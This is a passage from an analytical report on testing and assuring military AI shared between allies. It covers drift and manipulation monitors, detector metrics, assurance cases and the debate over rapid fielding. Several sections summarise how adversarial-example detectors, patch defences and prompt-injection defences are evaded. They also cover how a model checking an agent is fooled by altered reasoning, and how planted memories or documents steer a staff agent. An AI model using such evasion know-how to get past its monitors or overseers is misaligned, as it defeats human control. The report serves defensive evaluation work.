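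Suppose that 20% of the detections in A's acceptance tests were lorries, and that the share among last week's 2,000 detections is 26%. If each detection were of a different vehicle, the share would typically vary by about 0.9 percentage points from week to week by chance, and a rise of six points would be overwhelming evidence of drift. If the detections came from only 40 vehicles, each filmed 50 times by the drone, the typical variation would be about 6.3 points and the rise could easily be chance. The test should therefore count vehicles rather than frames. Even a genuine change does not reveal its cause, since the enemy may have brought up more lorries or disguised its launchers as lorries. A should also keep a fixed reference period, because a share that rises by one point a week never looks unusual compared with the week before.

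### Manipulated inputs and odd behaviour

A drift monitor is unlikely to react to a few manipulated frames, and a detector of unfamiliar inputs may miss them too, because an adversarial image can be almost identical to a normal one. Some detectors therefore look for traces of the manipulation. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) examined ten of these, including second neural networks trained to recognise attacks, statistical tests on the image or the network, and checks that blur the image or add randomness.

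A monitor can also look for attempts to develop an attack. An attacker who cannot see inside a model may have to submit many nearly identical images to find one that fools the model, and *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) describes a detector that spots them by keeping a history of queries. This might protect a model that one state offers to its allies over a network, but it would not detect an enemy who develops the attack on a stolen copy.

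Cross-checks between sensors can flag a possible attack without anyone specifying in advance what attacks look like. If the thermal camera shows a hot engine where the model finds nothing in the visible image, a patterned panel may be hiding a truck. But the camera may be misaligned, or the heat may come from a campfire, so engineers have to measure how often the sensors disagree in ordinary use before they can set a sensible alarm threshold. The check also fails if one disguise fools both sensors.

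Behavioural baselines describe the system's usual actions. Suppose B's staff agent normally reads 30 to 60 documents each morning and requests no more than two drone flights. A monitor could stop a run in which the agent requests nine flights or puts a battery's coordinates into a web search. This would catch some prompt injections without the monitor having to detect the planted text. But an agent that leaves a brigade out of its summary makes the same tool calls as normal. B would need another check to catch the omission, such as comparing the units named in the documents with those in the summary.

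### Detection rate, false-alarm rate and AUROC

Most of these monitors produce a score and raise an alert when it exceeds a chosen threshold. The detection rate is the share of anomalous inputs that trigger an alert, and the false-alarm rate is the share of normal inputs that do. Lowering the threshold raises both. The US Department of Defense gives the example of a chemical-agent detector whose supplier earns more for catching more attacks. Training then penalises missed attacks so heavily that false alarms may make the detector unusable.

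Researchers often summarise performance over all thresholds with the AUROC, the area under a curve that plots the detection rate against the false-alarm rate. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen anomalous input scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than chance (*STOOD-X methodology*, 2025).

A headquarters, however, has to work at one threshold. In *Learning to Verify*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) tested a detector on photographs of house numbers and measured an AUROC of about 0.72 against one type of attack. With the threshold set for 5% false alarms, the detector caught only 2.4% of those attacks, whereas flagging images at random would have caught 5%. B should therefore ask for the detection rate at the false-alarm rate its staff could tolerate.

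Another common measure, FPR95, has at least two definitions. *Disentangled Graph Prompting for Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (2026) defines it as the share of normal inputs flagged when the true positive rate is 95%, which in A's case would mean catching 95% of the anomalies. *OpenMIBOOD* (2025), a benchmark for medical images, sets the threshold so that the detector accepts 95% of normal inputs, so FPR95 is presumably the share of anomalies it misses. Suppose the scores of normal inputs follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and those of anomalies follow one with mean 3 and standard deviation 2. The AUROC is then 0.91, but FPR95 is 61% by the first definition and 25% by the second, so A and B could report very different figures for the same detector.

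### Why most alerts would be false

Rare attacks make even a good detector hard to use. Suppose an enemy has manipulated 1 frame in 10,000, and A's detector has a detection rate of 95% and a false-alarm rate of 1%. Among a million frames, 100 are manipulated and the detector flags 95 of them. It also flags 1% of the other 999,900, or 9,999 frames. Only 95 of the 10,094 alerts are correct, which is about 0.9%. In general,

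share of alerts that are correct = πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

where π is the share of manipulated frames (the base rate), d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate.

A drone that records 30 frames per second would produce about 1,090 alerts an hour, of which ten would be real. An analyst who needed 30 seconds for each alert would take nine hours to review one hour of flight. Raising the detection rate to 100% would still leave the share of correct alerts at about 1%. For half of the alerts to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 1 in 10,500.

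Counting detections by truck instead of by frame can raise the share of alerts that are correct. A panel on a truck roof may appear in hundreds of frames, but an analyst needs only one alert for the whole truck. If 1 truck in 100 carries a panel and the same two rates apply per truck, about half of the alerts are correct. Requiring several flagged frames in a row also reduces false alarms, but by less than multiplying the per-frame false alarm rates would suggest, because the cause of a false alarm in one frame, such as glare, is usually still there in the next.

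The base rate also differs between allies. Ally A might send ally B the same kind of alert from two sectors. If the enemy uses panels on one truck in ten in the first sector and one in a thousand in the second, about 91% of the alerts from the first are correct, but only 9% of those from the second. Ally B cannot tell from the detector's test results alone how seriously to take an alert.

### How attackers get past detectors

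The 95% in this example is too high if the enemy knows about the detector. Carlini and Wagner tested the ten detectors against three kinds of attacker: one who did not know that a detector existed, one who knew everything about it, and one who knew how it worked but had to build a substitute. Six detectors performed significantly worse than their developers had believed even against the uninformed attacker, and the fully informed attacker got past all ten.

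One of these defences, by Grosse and colleagues, added an "adversarial" class to a model that recognises handwritten digits. It caught 98.5% of attacks not designed to evade it. Carlini and Wagner then attacked the combined model, treating "adversarial" as one more wrong answer to avoid. They succeeded every time, with changes to the images only about 10% larger than those needed without the defence. On small colour photographs, this defence and a similar one needed a 40% false-alarm rate to catch 70% of attacks not designed to evade them.

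These results are old, but the methods are still in use and have not become much safer. Vashagh and Razavi-Far attacked detectors based on confidence, energy, feature distance and internal activations, tailoring each attack to its detector. At a threshold meant to allow 5% false alarms, the detectors caught between 0% and 2.4% of the attacks on three sets of small images. The AUROC was often below 0.1, so the detectors usually scored manipulated images as more normal than real ones. Flagging suspiciously normal images would probably not help for long, because an attacker could aim for an average score instead.

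Their own detector, which does better, adds a second network, the verifier, which starts as a copy of the classifier and then trains on attacks designed to fool both networks. The system raises an alert if the verifier gives the classifier's chosen label too low a probability. It caught 39% to 47% of attacks under the ℓ∞ limit used in training, including attacks from two procedures that the training had not covered. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, it caught only 22% to 29% of the ℓ∞ attacks. Under an attack that limited the ℓ2 size of the change instead, it caught under 3% on two of the three image sets and 62% on the third. The verifier took at most about 1.4 milliseconds per image.

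Patches are a different problem because they are large and visible. Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, compared defences that find and remove a patch before the model detects people. Without a defence, patches reduced average precision, a score that reflects both missed people and false detections, to about 31 out of 100. The three best defences raised it to about 76. Many of the defences were vulnerable to attackers who knew how they worked. A defence called PAD held up relatively well, partly because its complexity makes it hard for an attacker to compute useful gradients, but it took about 30 seconds per image. At that speed, keeping up with one drone's video at 30 frames per second would take about 900 computers.

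Accuracy in finding patches was also a poor measure of protection, because the defence that located them most accurately was not the one that best prevented successful attacks. In tests with printed patches, PAD sometimes mistook people for patches and erased them from the image. If A reports only how many patches its monitor finds, B still does not know how many vehicles the model misses. Zheng and colleagues filmed people from no more than nine metres away, so A would have to repeat these tests from the air.

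Monitors for language models have similar weaknesses. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) reports that Zhan and colleagues tested eight published defences against indirect prompt injection and bypassed all of them, with attack success rates above 50%.

### Why detection is nearly as hard as classification

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that the gap in difficulty between detecting an attack and correctly classifying the manipulated image is smaller than it seems, even though a detector only has to flag that something is wrong. Suppose a detector accepts the original image and labels it correctly, and for every version altered by up to ε it either raises an alert or gives the correct label. Anyone with this detector can build a classifier that gives the correct label for all changes up to ε/2 without ever raising an alert.

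The classifier first runs the detector on the altered image. If there is no alert, it returns the detector's label. If there is an alert, it searches all images within ε/2 of the altered one until it finds one the detector accepts, and returns that image's label. The search always succeeds, because the original is within ε/2 and the detector accepts it. Any image the search finds is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from the original, and the detector never accepts an image in that range with a wrong label, so the returned label is correct.

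Tramèr argues that researchers do not know how to make classifiers much more robust, even with unlimited time to search every nearby image. The main limit seems to be the amount of training data, and his method of building a robust classifier from a detector needs no extra data. Nobody could run the resulting classifier in practice, because the search would take far too long. A claim of excellent detection still implies a breakthrough in classification and deserves the same scepticism, although the argument does not prove that detection is impossible.

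B could use this to check A's report. The share of images on which a detector is robust is at least

1 − (false-alarm rate + share of attacks missed + ordinary error rate)

One published detector had a false-alarm rate of 20%, missed 19% of attacks of ℓ2 size up to 4, and mislabelled 5% of ordinary images. Subtracting these error rates from 100% leaves 56%, so a classifier with at least 56% robust accuracy at size 2 should exist. The best classifier Tramèr knew of reached 10%. He checked 14 published detectors this way, and the claims for 12 of them implied classifiers far better than any known at the time. Most of their developers had tested only against fixed attacks that were not designed to evade the detector. If A's figures imply something similar, B should ask for the results of an adaptive attack before relying on them.

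The proof requires a measure of distance in which the total distance after two steps is never greater than the sum of the steps. The usual measure of a patch, the number of adjoining pixels it covers, does not meet this requirement. A small patch on the left of an image and another on the right are two small steps, but a single patch of twice the size could not cover both areas. The result therefore does not directly apply to roof panels, and it is not relevant to whether A can detect drift or a new type of lorry.

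### Raising the attacker's cost and falling back safely

Supporters of detectors can reply that an imperfect one may still be worth having, because an enemy has to fool it as well as the model, which may require a larger or more conspicuous change. The evidence is mixed. Carlini and Wagner's attacks needed only about 10% more distortion on digits and less than 5% more on photographs to evade detection. The developers of the query-history detector, by contrast, report that an adaptive attack got past it only by adding so much noise that the attack defeated its own purpose. They were testing their own defence, so a determined outsider might do better.

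*Beyond Pattern Matching* argues that several unrelated checks are harder to evade together than one stronger check. This is plausible for A, since it is harder to make a panel that fools the model, hides the engine's heat and evades a patch detector than one that only fools the model. But the checks have to measure different things. Confidence and energy are both computed from the same logits, so using both adds little. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* concludes that no current defence combines practical robustness, mathematical guarantees and the ability to work on large models, which is a reason to limit the damage from attacks that get through.

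The US Department of Defense describes a design called runtime assurance, in which a monitor checks whether the system's input, output or state falls outside the range covered in training, or whether a tiny change in the input would change the output. If so, the system switches to a simpler, more dependable alternative, which may be a human operator.

Suppose A's model finds 95% of vehicles, its fallback finds 80%, and attacks hide every vehicle from the model but do not affect the fallback. With a 5% false alarm rate, the system finds 94.25% of vehicles when nobody is attacking, 0.75 percentage points fewer than the model alone. If the monitor catches 40% of attacks, the system finds 32% of the vehicles under attack instead of none. The monitor is then worth having if the enemy manipulates more than about 2% of the drone's footage. If it catches only 2% of attacks, like the best of the simple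 detectors under direct attack, the enemy would have to manipulate more than about 32% of the footage for the monitor to be worth having. A monitor that misses most attacks can therefore still be useful, but probably not if an informed enemy can almost always evade it.

The fallback also gives the enemy something new to attack. Anyone can make a truck look strange with bright paint, and if the fallback is an analyst who can watch only one screen, fifty painted trucks may overwhelm that analyst. The department tells testers to verify that the monitor recognises in real time when the model is unreliable, that switching in both directions is quick enough, and that the alternative can do the job when needed. If a person takes over, testers must also consider fatigue, attention and response time. They should run these tests while the enemy team deliberately triggers alerts.

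### What allies would have to agree

B might ask A for its detector instead of its alerts, but many detectors depend on the internal features of one network. *GraphRectify* (2026) treats moving a detector to another network as a research problem. Sharing alerts is probably easier, if the two states agree on what the alerts mean.

Allies first need common baseline data. If country A's baseline images come from farmland in summer, a snow-covered road is an anomaly for A but normal for country B. The TAID Working Group recommends a "golden data set", a fixed set on which engineers check every version of a model. Allies could keep one for monitors, with normal images from each country's terrain and seasons, and record the source, date and known gaps of each part. Where secrecy prevents this, each country should at least state the conditions its baseline covers.

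The raw scores of two detectors are not comparable, since an energy of −7 and a feature distance of 12 are on unrelated scales. State A could instead report how the frame ranks against the shared baseline, for example that it scored higher than 99.7% of normal frames. The states would also have to agree on the false-alarm rate used to set the alert threshold. This rate could vary by purpose, because State B's artillery staff may want a more sensitive setting than its drone planners.

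Publishing the exact thresholds is riskier than sharing the measured rates. *TriShieldRAG* (2026), a study of defences for language models that look up documents, describes a detector that an attacker could defeat just by reading the specification, because its thresholds are fixed and published. Allies could restrict the thresholds and share only the rates, but A's red team should still assume that the enemy has both.

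An alert has to travel with the track it concerns and be short enough for a busy data link. The example below contains the minimum B would need.

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Kind of anomaly | Possible manipulation: visible and thermal images disagree |
| Object | Track number, time and sensor |
| Versions | Model, monitor and baseline data |
| Score | Higher than 99.7% of normal frames in the shared baseline |
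| Measured performance at this threshold | 1% false alarms; 40% detection under adaptive attack |
| Action already taken | A has withheld the vehicle's label and saved the video |
| Status | No analyst has checked it yet |

B also needs to know when the monitor is not running. Otherwise, if the monitor fails or the drone switches it off to save power, B's staff might assume that A has checked a track because it has no alert. Even when the monitor is working, the absence of an alert is weak evidence that nothing is wrong if the detection rate is 40%.

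The response should depend on the kind of anomaly. For an unfamiliar vehicle, B's staff could ask for the video before using the track. Drift calls for new tests and perhaps a temporary limit on what B uses the model for. A sign of manipulation is a reason to check with another sensor and keep the original recording for the red team. If an agent behaves oddly, somebody must be able to stop it at once, and US policy already requires that forces be able to disengage systems that misbehave. Allies would have to agree in advance whether an alert from A automatically blocks an engagement by B or only warns B's commander. An automatic block is safer against false targets, but an enemy could protect its vehicles by triggering alerts.

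Confirmed anomalies should then go into the shared test set. An analyst has to establish what the object was, and A should record who confirmed it and how. If A also uses the images for training, it should keep separate ones for testing, since a model that has trained on an image will probably pass a test on it. Each addition changes the test, so the allies need numbered versions of the set to compare old and new scores. Under the TAID Working Group's process, any change to a deployed component sends the system back to integration testing or an earlier stage.

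The test set would still be biased towards attacks that the monitors can already catch. In the example with a million frames, five manipulated frames escape detection. If A's analysts checked 10,000 of the unflagged frames at random, they would have about a 5% chance of finding any of the five. A is more likely to learn of a missed attack when troops capture a truck with a panel on its roof, or when B's sensors find a vehicle that A's model did not report. The agreement should therefore give B a way to send such cases to A, even when no monitor has raised an alert.

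## What a robustness result can justify

Suppose A's red team has fitted real trucks with panels, nets and paint, flown the drone past them and given A's defence ministry the model's detection rate. Someone still has to decide whether the drone may fly missions, and B has to decide whether to use the drone's tracks to plan artillery fire.

### A small assurance case

An assurance case is a structured set of claims, the evidence for them, and the argument that connects the two. Kapusta and colleagues put the same claim at the top of every case: the system will do what it is meant to do, within a stated scope and throughout its life, without creating unacceptable risks. They write "unacceptable" because no system is free of risk. Developers split this claim into smaller, checkable ones. The system counts as assured only when the people responsible for it, and those who depend on it, accept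 the case.

A case for A's vehicle model might contain the following claims. The figures are invented.

| Claim | Evidence | Why the evidence supports the claim |
|---|---|---|
| In daylight over summer farmland, the model finds at least 90% of vehicles | It found 1,140 of 1,200 on test flights | The flights matched the heights, speeds and crops of the mission area |
| Panels, nets and paint do not push this below 75% | It found 102 of 120 disguised vehicles | The red team had the model, which the enemy probably does not |
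| Analysts correct most wrong labels before A sends a track | They corrected 44 of 50 planted errors | They worked at normal mission speed |
| Every drone carries the tested model | The checksum of each model file matches | Almost any change to a file changes its checksum |

The model detected 85% of the disguised vehicles. Allowing for chance, the true rate under those conditions is probably at least 79%, above the 75% in the claim. But the claim also depends on the third column. If the red team had tried only ready-made panels, the same 102 detections would be little evidence of how the model would perform against an enemy who designs its own.

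*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) warns that claims and evidence create only the appearance of assurance unless a sound argument connects them. It also separates testing and evaluation from the decision to field a system, which weighs the results against operational need, cost and schedule. Someone outside the test organisation usually makes that decision.

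A case like this is more useful to B than a single score because B can accept parts of it. B might trust the checksums and the work of A's analysts but reject the claim about farmland, since its own troops are in towns in winter.

### From the test result to the decision to field

If A's ministry relied on the robustness test alone, its reasoning would be roughly this:

1. The enemy will attack the model.
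2. The threat model covers the attacks that matter.
3. The version that A tested is the version that it flies.
4. The pass mark reflects the risk of the mission.
5. The model passed, so A may field it.

A sceptic could argue that fog is a greater threat to A than the enemy is. Suppose fog appears in 30% of the drone's footage and lowers the detection rate by 20 percentage points, while panels appear in 2% of the footage and lower it by 60 points. Averaged over all the footage, fog lowers the detection rate by 6 points and panels lower it by 1.2, so on this argument a ministry with a limited budget should work on fog first. Even the 2% may be too high, since nobody has published a measurement of how much deception degrades an army's AI in combat.

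However, fog hides field kitchens and rocket launchers alike, while an enemy with few panels will put them on the launchers. The enemy's effort also depends on how much damage the drone does. An enemy has little reason to fool a model that guides no fire, so a first month without attacks is poor evidence about the sixth. It is reasonable to assume that the enemy will attack a system that matters, but A still needs to test in fog.

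The premise about the threat model is harder to defend. A's red team tried the disguises it could think of, and an enemy who learns what they were will choose something else. Testing more attacks does not solve this, because tests can show that a system has faults but not that it has none, an old rule of software testing that Richard and colleagues repeat.

A can narrow its claim. Makers of self-driving cars state the weather, roads and speeds for which they have designed a car, and they test against that statement. A could similarly claim resistance to panels, nets and paint seen from 50 to 500 metres, and name an officer who accepts the risk from everything else. Richard and colleagues doubt that this method transfers fully to command and control, because a contested battlefield is harder to describe in advance than a road. An enemy will also look for whatever A left out of the claim. The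 premise as A's ministry states it is almost certainly false. The narrower version is defensible, but B has to check that it covers the attacks B fears.

Matching checksums confirm only that A is flying the model file it tested, and the file is just one part of the system. An update to the camera's sharpening software can alter every pixel the model receives, and a new detection threshold changes which vehicles A reports. Freezing the whole system would keep the test result valid, but the model would become outdated as the enemy introduced new vehicles and paint. A's best option is to record the whole configuration, including the camera software and the threshold, and to repeat the relevant tests when any part changes. This is manageable for a vehicle recogniser because it does not change by itself.

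The pass mark of 75% also needs a justification. One way to find a threshold is to start from the harm that errors cause. Let p be the probability that a track labelled "launcher" really is a launcher, M the harm of leaving a real launcher alone, and L the harm of acting on a false one. Acting is better than waiting if p × M is greater than (1 − p) × L, or

p > L / (L + M)

If hitting a civilian lorry is 50 times as bad as missing a launcher, B should not fire unless p exceeds 98%. If B is only deciding where to send the next drone, and a wasted flight is half as bad as a missed launcher, 33% is enough. Suppose the area contains 20 launchers and 1,000 lorries, and the model finds 19 of the launchers but also labels 10 of the lorries (1%) as launchers. Only 19 of the 29 launcher tracks, or 66%, are then correct, which is enough to justify a drone flight but not an artillery strike.

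Any pass mark below 100% implies some ratio for weighing civilian deaths against missed launchers, and writing that ratio down at least allows lawyers and commanders to reject it. Many officers and lawyers would object that nobody should weigh them at 50 to 1. In The Cipher Brief's *Breaking Down our "Red October" Moment for AI*, a former chief AI officer of the US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency calls the legal principle of distinction between military and civilian targets absolute. Kapusta and colleagues leave pass marks to each programme, so A and B may choose different ones without breaking the rules.

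The argument as a whole is weaker than its individual premises. If B is 90% confident in each of the first four premises, and they are independent, it can be only 66% confident that all four hold. If they are not independent, the figure could be as low as 60%.

Even if all four hold, the conclusion does not follow, because a model that resists panels may still fail in fog, be unlawful to use, or lead its operators to trust it too much. But a mediocre result does not always rule out fielding. War on the Rocks reports that in evaluations up to 2024, the US targeting system Maven identified objects correctly 60% of the time, against 84% for human analysts. An army might still want such a system for its speed. The decision depends on how the model compares with the people it would assist or replace, so A should show the disguised trucks to its analysts as well.

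### Robustness among other requirements

American and British policy treats resistance to attack as one requirement among several. The US Department of Defense's February 2025 guidebook lists sensitivity to small input changes as one of five obstacles to comprehensive testing. The department also wants early tests of human-machine teaming and of calibrated trust, meaning that people rely on a system about as much as its reliability justifies.

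The guidebook gives testers a role in writing requirements so that the requirements can be tested. For example, "the model must resist deception" is too vague to test, but "the model must find 75% of vehicles under the listed panels and nets" is specific enough. However, the guidebook is guidance rather than law, and the department has left much of the testing of generative AI to later editions.

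Kapusta and colleagues, who work in or with the US defence department's AI office, list six challenges: adversarial threats, data quality, unpredictability, lack of explainability, change through learning, and integration with existing systems and people. They treat an attacker as an external cause of risk, so the same assessment covers the risks from a patterned panel and a broken sensor. Evidence from safety, cyber security and legal reviews can support a single assurance case, so developers don't have to repeat tests for different offices.

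The American framework does not prescribe how to test, though. A programme could attack its model with FGSM, a one-step method that often misses adversarial examples, and still complete every step if the reviewers accepted the result. B should therefore not treat assurance under the framework as evidence of any particular level of robustness.

JSP 936, the UK Ministry of Defence's directive on dependable AI, is the ministry's principal policy framework for adopting AI. *JSP 936 V1.1 Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence (UK MoD)*, an entry in the AI policy database AGORA, lists the directive's five principles as human centricity, responsibility, understanding, bias and harm mitigation, and reliability. The directive also covers quality, safety, security and assurance. Resistance to deception presumably falls under both reliability and security.

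According to the military-ethics training cards *Principles into Practice*, the directive also requires qualified staff who understand a system's behaviour and limits. Their understanding can matter as much as the model's robustness. An analyst who knows that stripes can hide a truck from the model has a reason to look at the video. The law firm Burges Salmon says Britain's Defence AI Centre has published a handbook organised around a system's life cycle, because the system's risks and obligations change over time.

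Richard and colleagues sort test practices into eight dimensions, some of which overlap. "Robustness" includes both degraded inputs and deliberate attacks, while "security" covers attacks on the models, tools and memory. A system could therefore get a good "robustness" result from tests in rain and fog alone, so B should ask which tests produced the result.

### Why agents weaken the argument

In June 2026 the Pentagon launched Agent Network, in which AI agents are meant to scan intelligence continuously and present commanders with options, and promised to test it rigorously. Richard and colleagues examined how much confidence existing test methods could give in such systems. They extracted 240 test practices from 26 documents, mostly American, British and NATO ones, interviewed about a dozen experts, and asked what each practice assumes about the system under test. They found eight assumptions,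 and agents weaken all of them.

| What established tests assume | Why this is doubtful for an agent |
|---|---|
| Testers can sort behaviour into classes and sample each one | Two orders to move a unit look alike, but one leaves the main attack unprotected |
| Testers know the inputs in advance | The agent chooses which sources to consult, and the text it finds may contain instructions |
| The connected tools and systems are fixed | The agent may gain tools or subordinate agents after certification |
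| Repeated runs are independent samples of a stable process | Each step depends on the last, so small differences grow |
| Evidence stays valid until someone declares a change | The agent's memory can alter its behaviour without a new software version |
| The objective is fixed | The agent sets its own intermediate goals and may reorder its priorities |
| Parts that work alone are a reliable guide to the whole | Agents exchange free text, and plans that are sound separately may contradict each other |
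| A human can supervise the system | The agent may act too fast, or change too much, for its operator to follow |

Small differences between runs can add up quickly. Suppose B's staff agent takes 30 steps to produce the morning summary, and each step has a 98% chance of matching the same step in a reference run. The chance that the whole run matches is 0.98³⁰, or about 55%. Many of the differences will be harmless, but a tester who runs the agent once sees only one of many possible runs.

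If an agent remembers what it has read, a forged document from March could still affect its summaries in May, although nobody has updated the software. A test that starts with an empty memory would miss this attack. Testers could plant false memories and check what the agent does weeks later.

Combining systems also creates risks for allies. Richard and colleagues cite an experiment by Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt in which an attacker obtained unsafe output 43% of the time by using two models together, although each complied less than 3% of the time when attacked alone. The experiment did not involve a command system, but it shows that models that are safe separately can be unsafe together. The review also describes a coalition system that combines reports from several nations' agents. When another nation connects its agent, the system's certificate no longer describes the system in use,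 even if every national agent has passed its own tests.

Richard and colleagues conclude that public test practice cannot support broad claims about such systems, but that four narrower kinds of claim may survive if the methods mature. For B's agent, they might look like this:

- **A bounded mission.** The agent summarises captured papers and vehicle tracks for the artillery staff, and B makes no claim about any other use.
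- **Correct steps as well as correct answers.** Testers check which documents the agent opened and which tools it used, because a good summary can conceal a harmful action.
- **Enforced limits.** A separate program blocks any change to the target list that an officer has not approved.
- **Known variation.** B runs the agent 50 times on the same documents and reports how often it leaves out a unit.

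Enforced limits are probably the most useful of these against an enemy, provided the rule is right and the agent can't get around it. Checking the agent's steps is less secure if another language model does it. In one study the review cites, changing an agent's recorded reasoning but not its actions raised the checking model's false-positive rate by up to 90%.

In the review, Richard and colleagues inferred the weaknesses from the properties of agents and did not demonstrate them in trials, and classified programmes may already have better methods. They did not assess how to restore human supervision, although many armed forces rely on it most. They also excluded traditional machine learning, so the review does not directly concern A's vehicle recogniser. A's claim that it flies the version it tested may be quite strong, but the same claim about B's agent could be false by the end of the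 first week.

### The dispute over speed

The January 2026 strategy of the Department of War (2026), as the US defence department now calls itself, set the 30-day deadline for adopting new models. It will make suppliers' ability to meet that deadline a primary criterion in future purchases. The strategy lists test and evaluation among the "blockers" to rapid fielding, along with contracting, hiring and restrictions on sharing data. It also creates a Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly and may waive any requirement not set by statute. In Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, Secretary Pete Hegseth says the department now treats such barriers as operational risks.

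The department's central argument is that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) reports Under Secretary Emil Michael's view that the department has historically deployed too little AI. Delay can also make a force easier to attack. Opus 5 resisted prompt injection better than Opus 4.8, so staff who wait a year for approval of the newer model may spend that year using the more vulnerable one.

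Some delays also have little to do with careful testing. The commentary in War on the Rocks criticizes the strategy but calls the removal of non-statutory barriers long overdue, and it reports that permission to run a system on a government network can take 12 to 18 months. Kapusta and colleagues blame part of the slow adoption on uncertainty about what tests a system needs.

The Pentagon had already reduced its operational test office, which oversees the testing of major weapons. The Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025) justified this by citing an internal review that had found redundant and non-statutory functions. According to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025), the order cut the staff from 94 to 46. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), an audit for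 Congress, counts 89 authorised civilian positions in May 2025, 30 that June and, after some were restored, 45 in January 2026. The number of programmes on the office's oversight list fell from 265 in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025, although GAO attributes this to several factors.

Hegseth expected his cuts to the Pentagon's test office, DOT&E, to save $300 million a year. Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth Pressed by Democrats Over Cuts to Pentagon Test Office* (2025) reports that two Democratic lawmakers called the cuts dangerous. The Project On Government Oversight objects in *Cuts to DOT&E Weapons Testing Put Troops at Risk* (2025) that the office also lost its authority to hire the contractors who had filled gaps in its expertise. It points out that operational tests examine whether a weapon is useful in combat, while other tests may show only that it meets its specifications.

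The Barrier Removal Board cannot waive the office's statutory duty to oversee major programmes. But a commercial language model on a staff officer's computer may not count as one, so the law may offer the least protection where the 30-day target applies. GAO asks whether Congress should require oversight of more non-major programmes.

Critics mainly answer that the department lacks the means to test models as fast as it wants to field them. The War on the Rocks commentary describes shortages of engineers and computing power, and a reliance on benchmarks that suppliers provide. It also argues that haste can defeat its own purpose, because when nobody has mapped a model's failures, operators learn to distrust it and stop using it. This is plausible, but the commentary does not measure how often it happens.

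The former geospatial-agency official goes further and says that safety and performance do not really conflict. The official wants the government to accredit a model separately for each use, with no blanket approval. Accreditation by use is sensible, but safety and performance do sometimes conflict. Adversarial training usually reduces accuracy somewhat on ordinary images, and every test takes time.

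To decide whether B should switch to the new agent before testing it, the two sides would have to know how likely it is to have a serious hidden flaw. Suppose an enemy plants one forged document a day, and 5% of these attacks succeed against B's old agent and 2% against the new one. Testing the new agent takes 30 days. If B keeps the old agent during the tests, it can expect 1.5 successful attacks. If it switches at once, it can expect 0.6. But if the new agent has a hidden flaw that lets half of the attacks succeed, B can expect 15 before the tests finish. Switching at once is therefore better only if the chance of such a flaw is below about 6%.

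The case for testing first is much stronger if B had no agent before, because while B waits, it goes without the agent's benefits but isn't exposed to prompt injection. In either case, the department's general statement about risk is not enough to decide whether to test first. The department would need a record of how often new versions turn out to have serious flaws, and only regular testing can produce one.

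The dispute affects allies because B cannot see which American requirements the board has waived. If A were the United States, its assurance case should list every waived test and name whoever accepted the resulting risk. B could then run the missing tests itself or restrict its uses of the system.

### When the evidence expires

Kapusta and colleagues require reassessment at regular intervals, after major changes, and when someone identifies an unexpected risk. Evidence about adversarial robustness can become outdated even if the system has not changed, because attackers learn. For example, an argument that relies on the model's secrecy no longer holds as soon as the enemy recovers a working model from a crashed drone.

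A could write the conditions for expiry into its assurance case. The table gives some examples.

| Event | What is now in doubt | What A should do |
|---|---|---|
| The enemy captures a drone with the model on board | The attacker's assumed knowledge | Use only results from attackers who had the model |
| Researchers publish a stronger attack | The strength of the earlier tests | Run the new attack on the current version |
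| Engineers retrain the model | Whether A flies what it tested | Repeat the accuracy tests and design new panels |
| The supplier updates the camera software | The link between test footage and current footage | Repeat a sample of the field tests |
| B starts using the tracks for artillery fire | The pass mark | Evaluate the existing data against a stricter one |
| Six months pass without any of these | Anything that A failed to notice | Repeat a sample of all the tests |

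After A retrains its model, it needs a red team to attack the new version directly. Replaying the old footage through the retrained model takes only a few hours, but it will tend to exaggerate the model's robustness, because the red team designed the panels in that footage to fool the previous version. The new model may resist those panels and fail on others.

The number of trials matters too. Suppose an update lowers the detection rate for disguised vehicles from 85% to 75%. If A makes 120 passes with each version and applies a one-sided test at the 5% level, it will miss the drop nearly four times in ten. About 195 passes per version would reduce this to two in ten. No field team could fly that many passes for every small update, so A might rely on digital tests for minor changes and reserve the flights for larger ones.

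For agents, Richard and colleagues describe several ways to find out whether the evidence is still valid. One is to keep a frozen copy of the agent as it was at certification, give it a sample of the documents the working agent receives, and compare what the two do. A large difference would reopen the approval even if nobody had announced an update. They also describe approving a limited range of changes in advance, as American regulators do for medical devices, so that only changes outside it need a full review. But nobody yet knows how much an agent's behaviour has to change before the old results stop being useful.

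Staged fielding could reconcile some of this with a 30-day target. On the first day, a test centre could run its stored attacks on the new model. A human red team could then test it for two or three weeks while a few staff used it for tasks without access to targets. The centre would approve wider use one task at a time, with an expiry date for each approval.

A must also tell B when an approval lapses. Link 16 will still carry tracks from a model whose approval has expired, and B's artillery staff would see the same label on the map. A could attach the status of its assurance case to each track, or stop sending tracks from that model until A has repeated the tests.

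## Common benchmarks and joint test protocols

If allied states A and B want to compare their vehicle models' scores, they need a common benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks, data and scoring rules. They also have to agree on the terms used in the report, the adversary the test assumes and how good a result must be. Civil standards bodies have done much of the work on terminology, but no public standard seems to specify how robust a military model must be.

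### From shared words to shared pass marks

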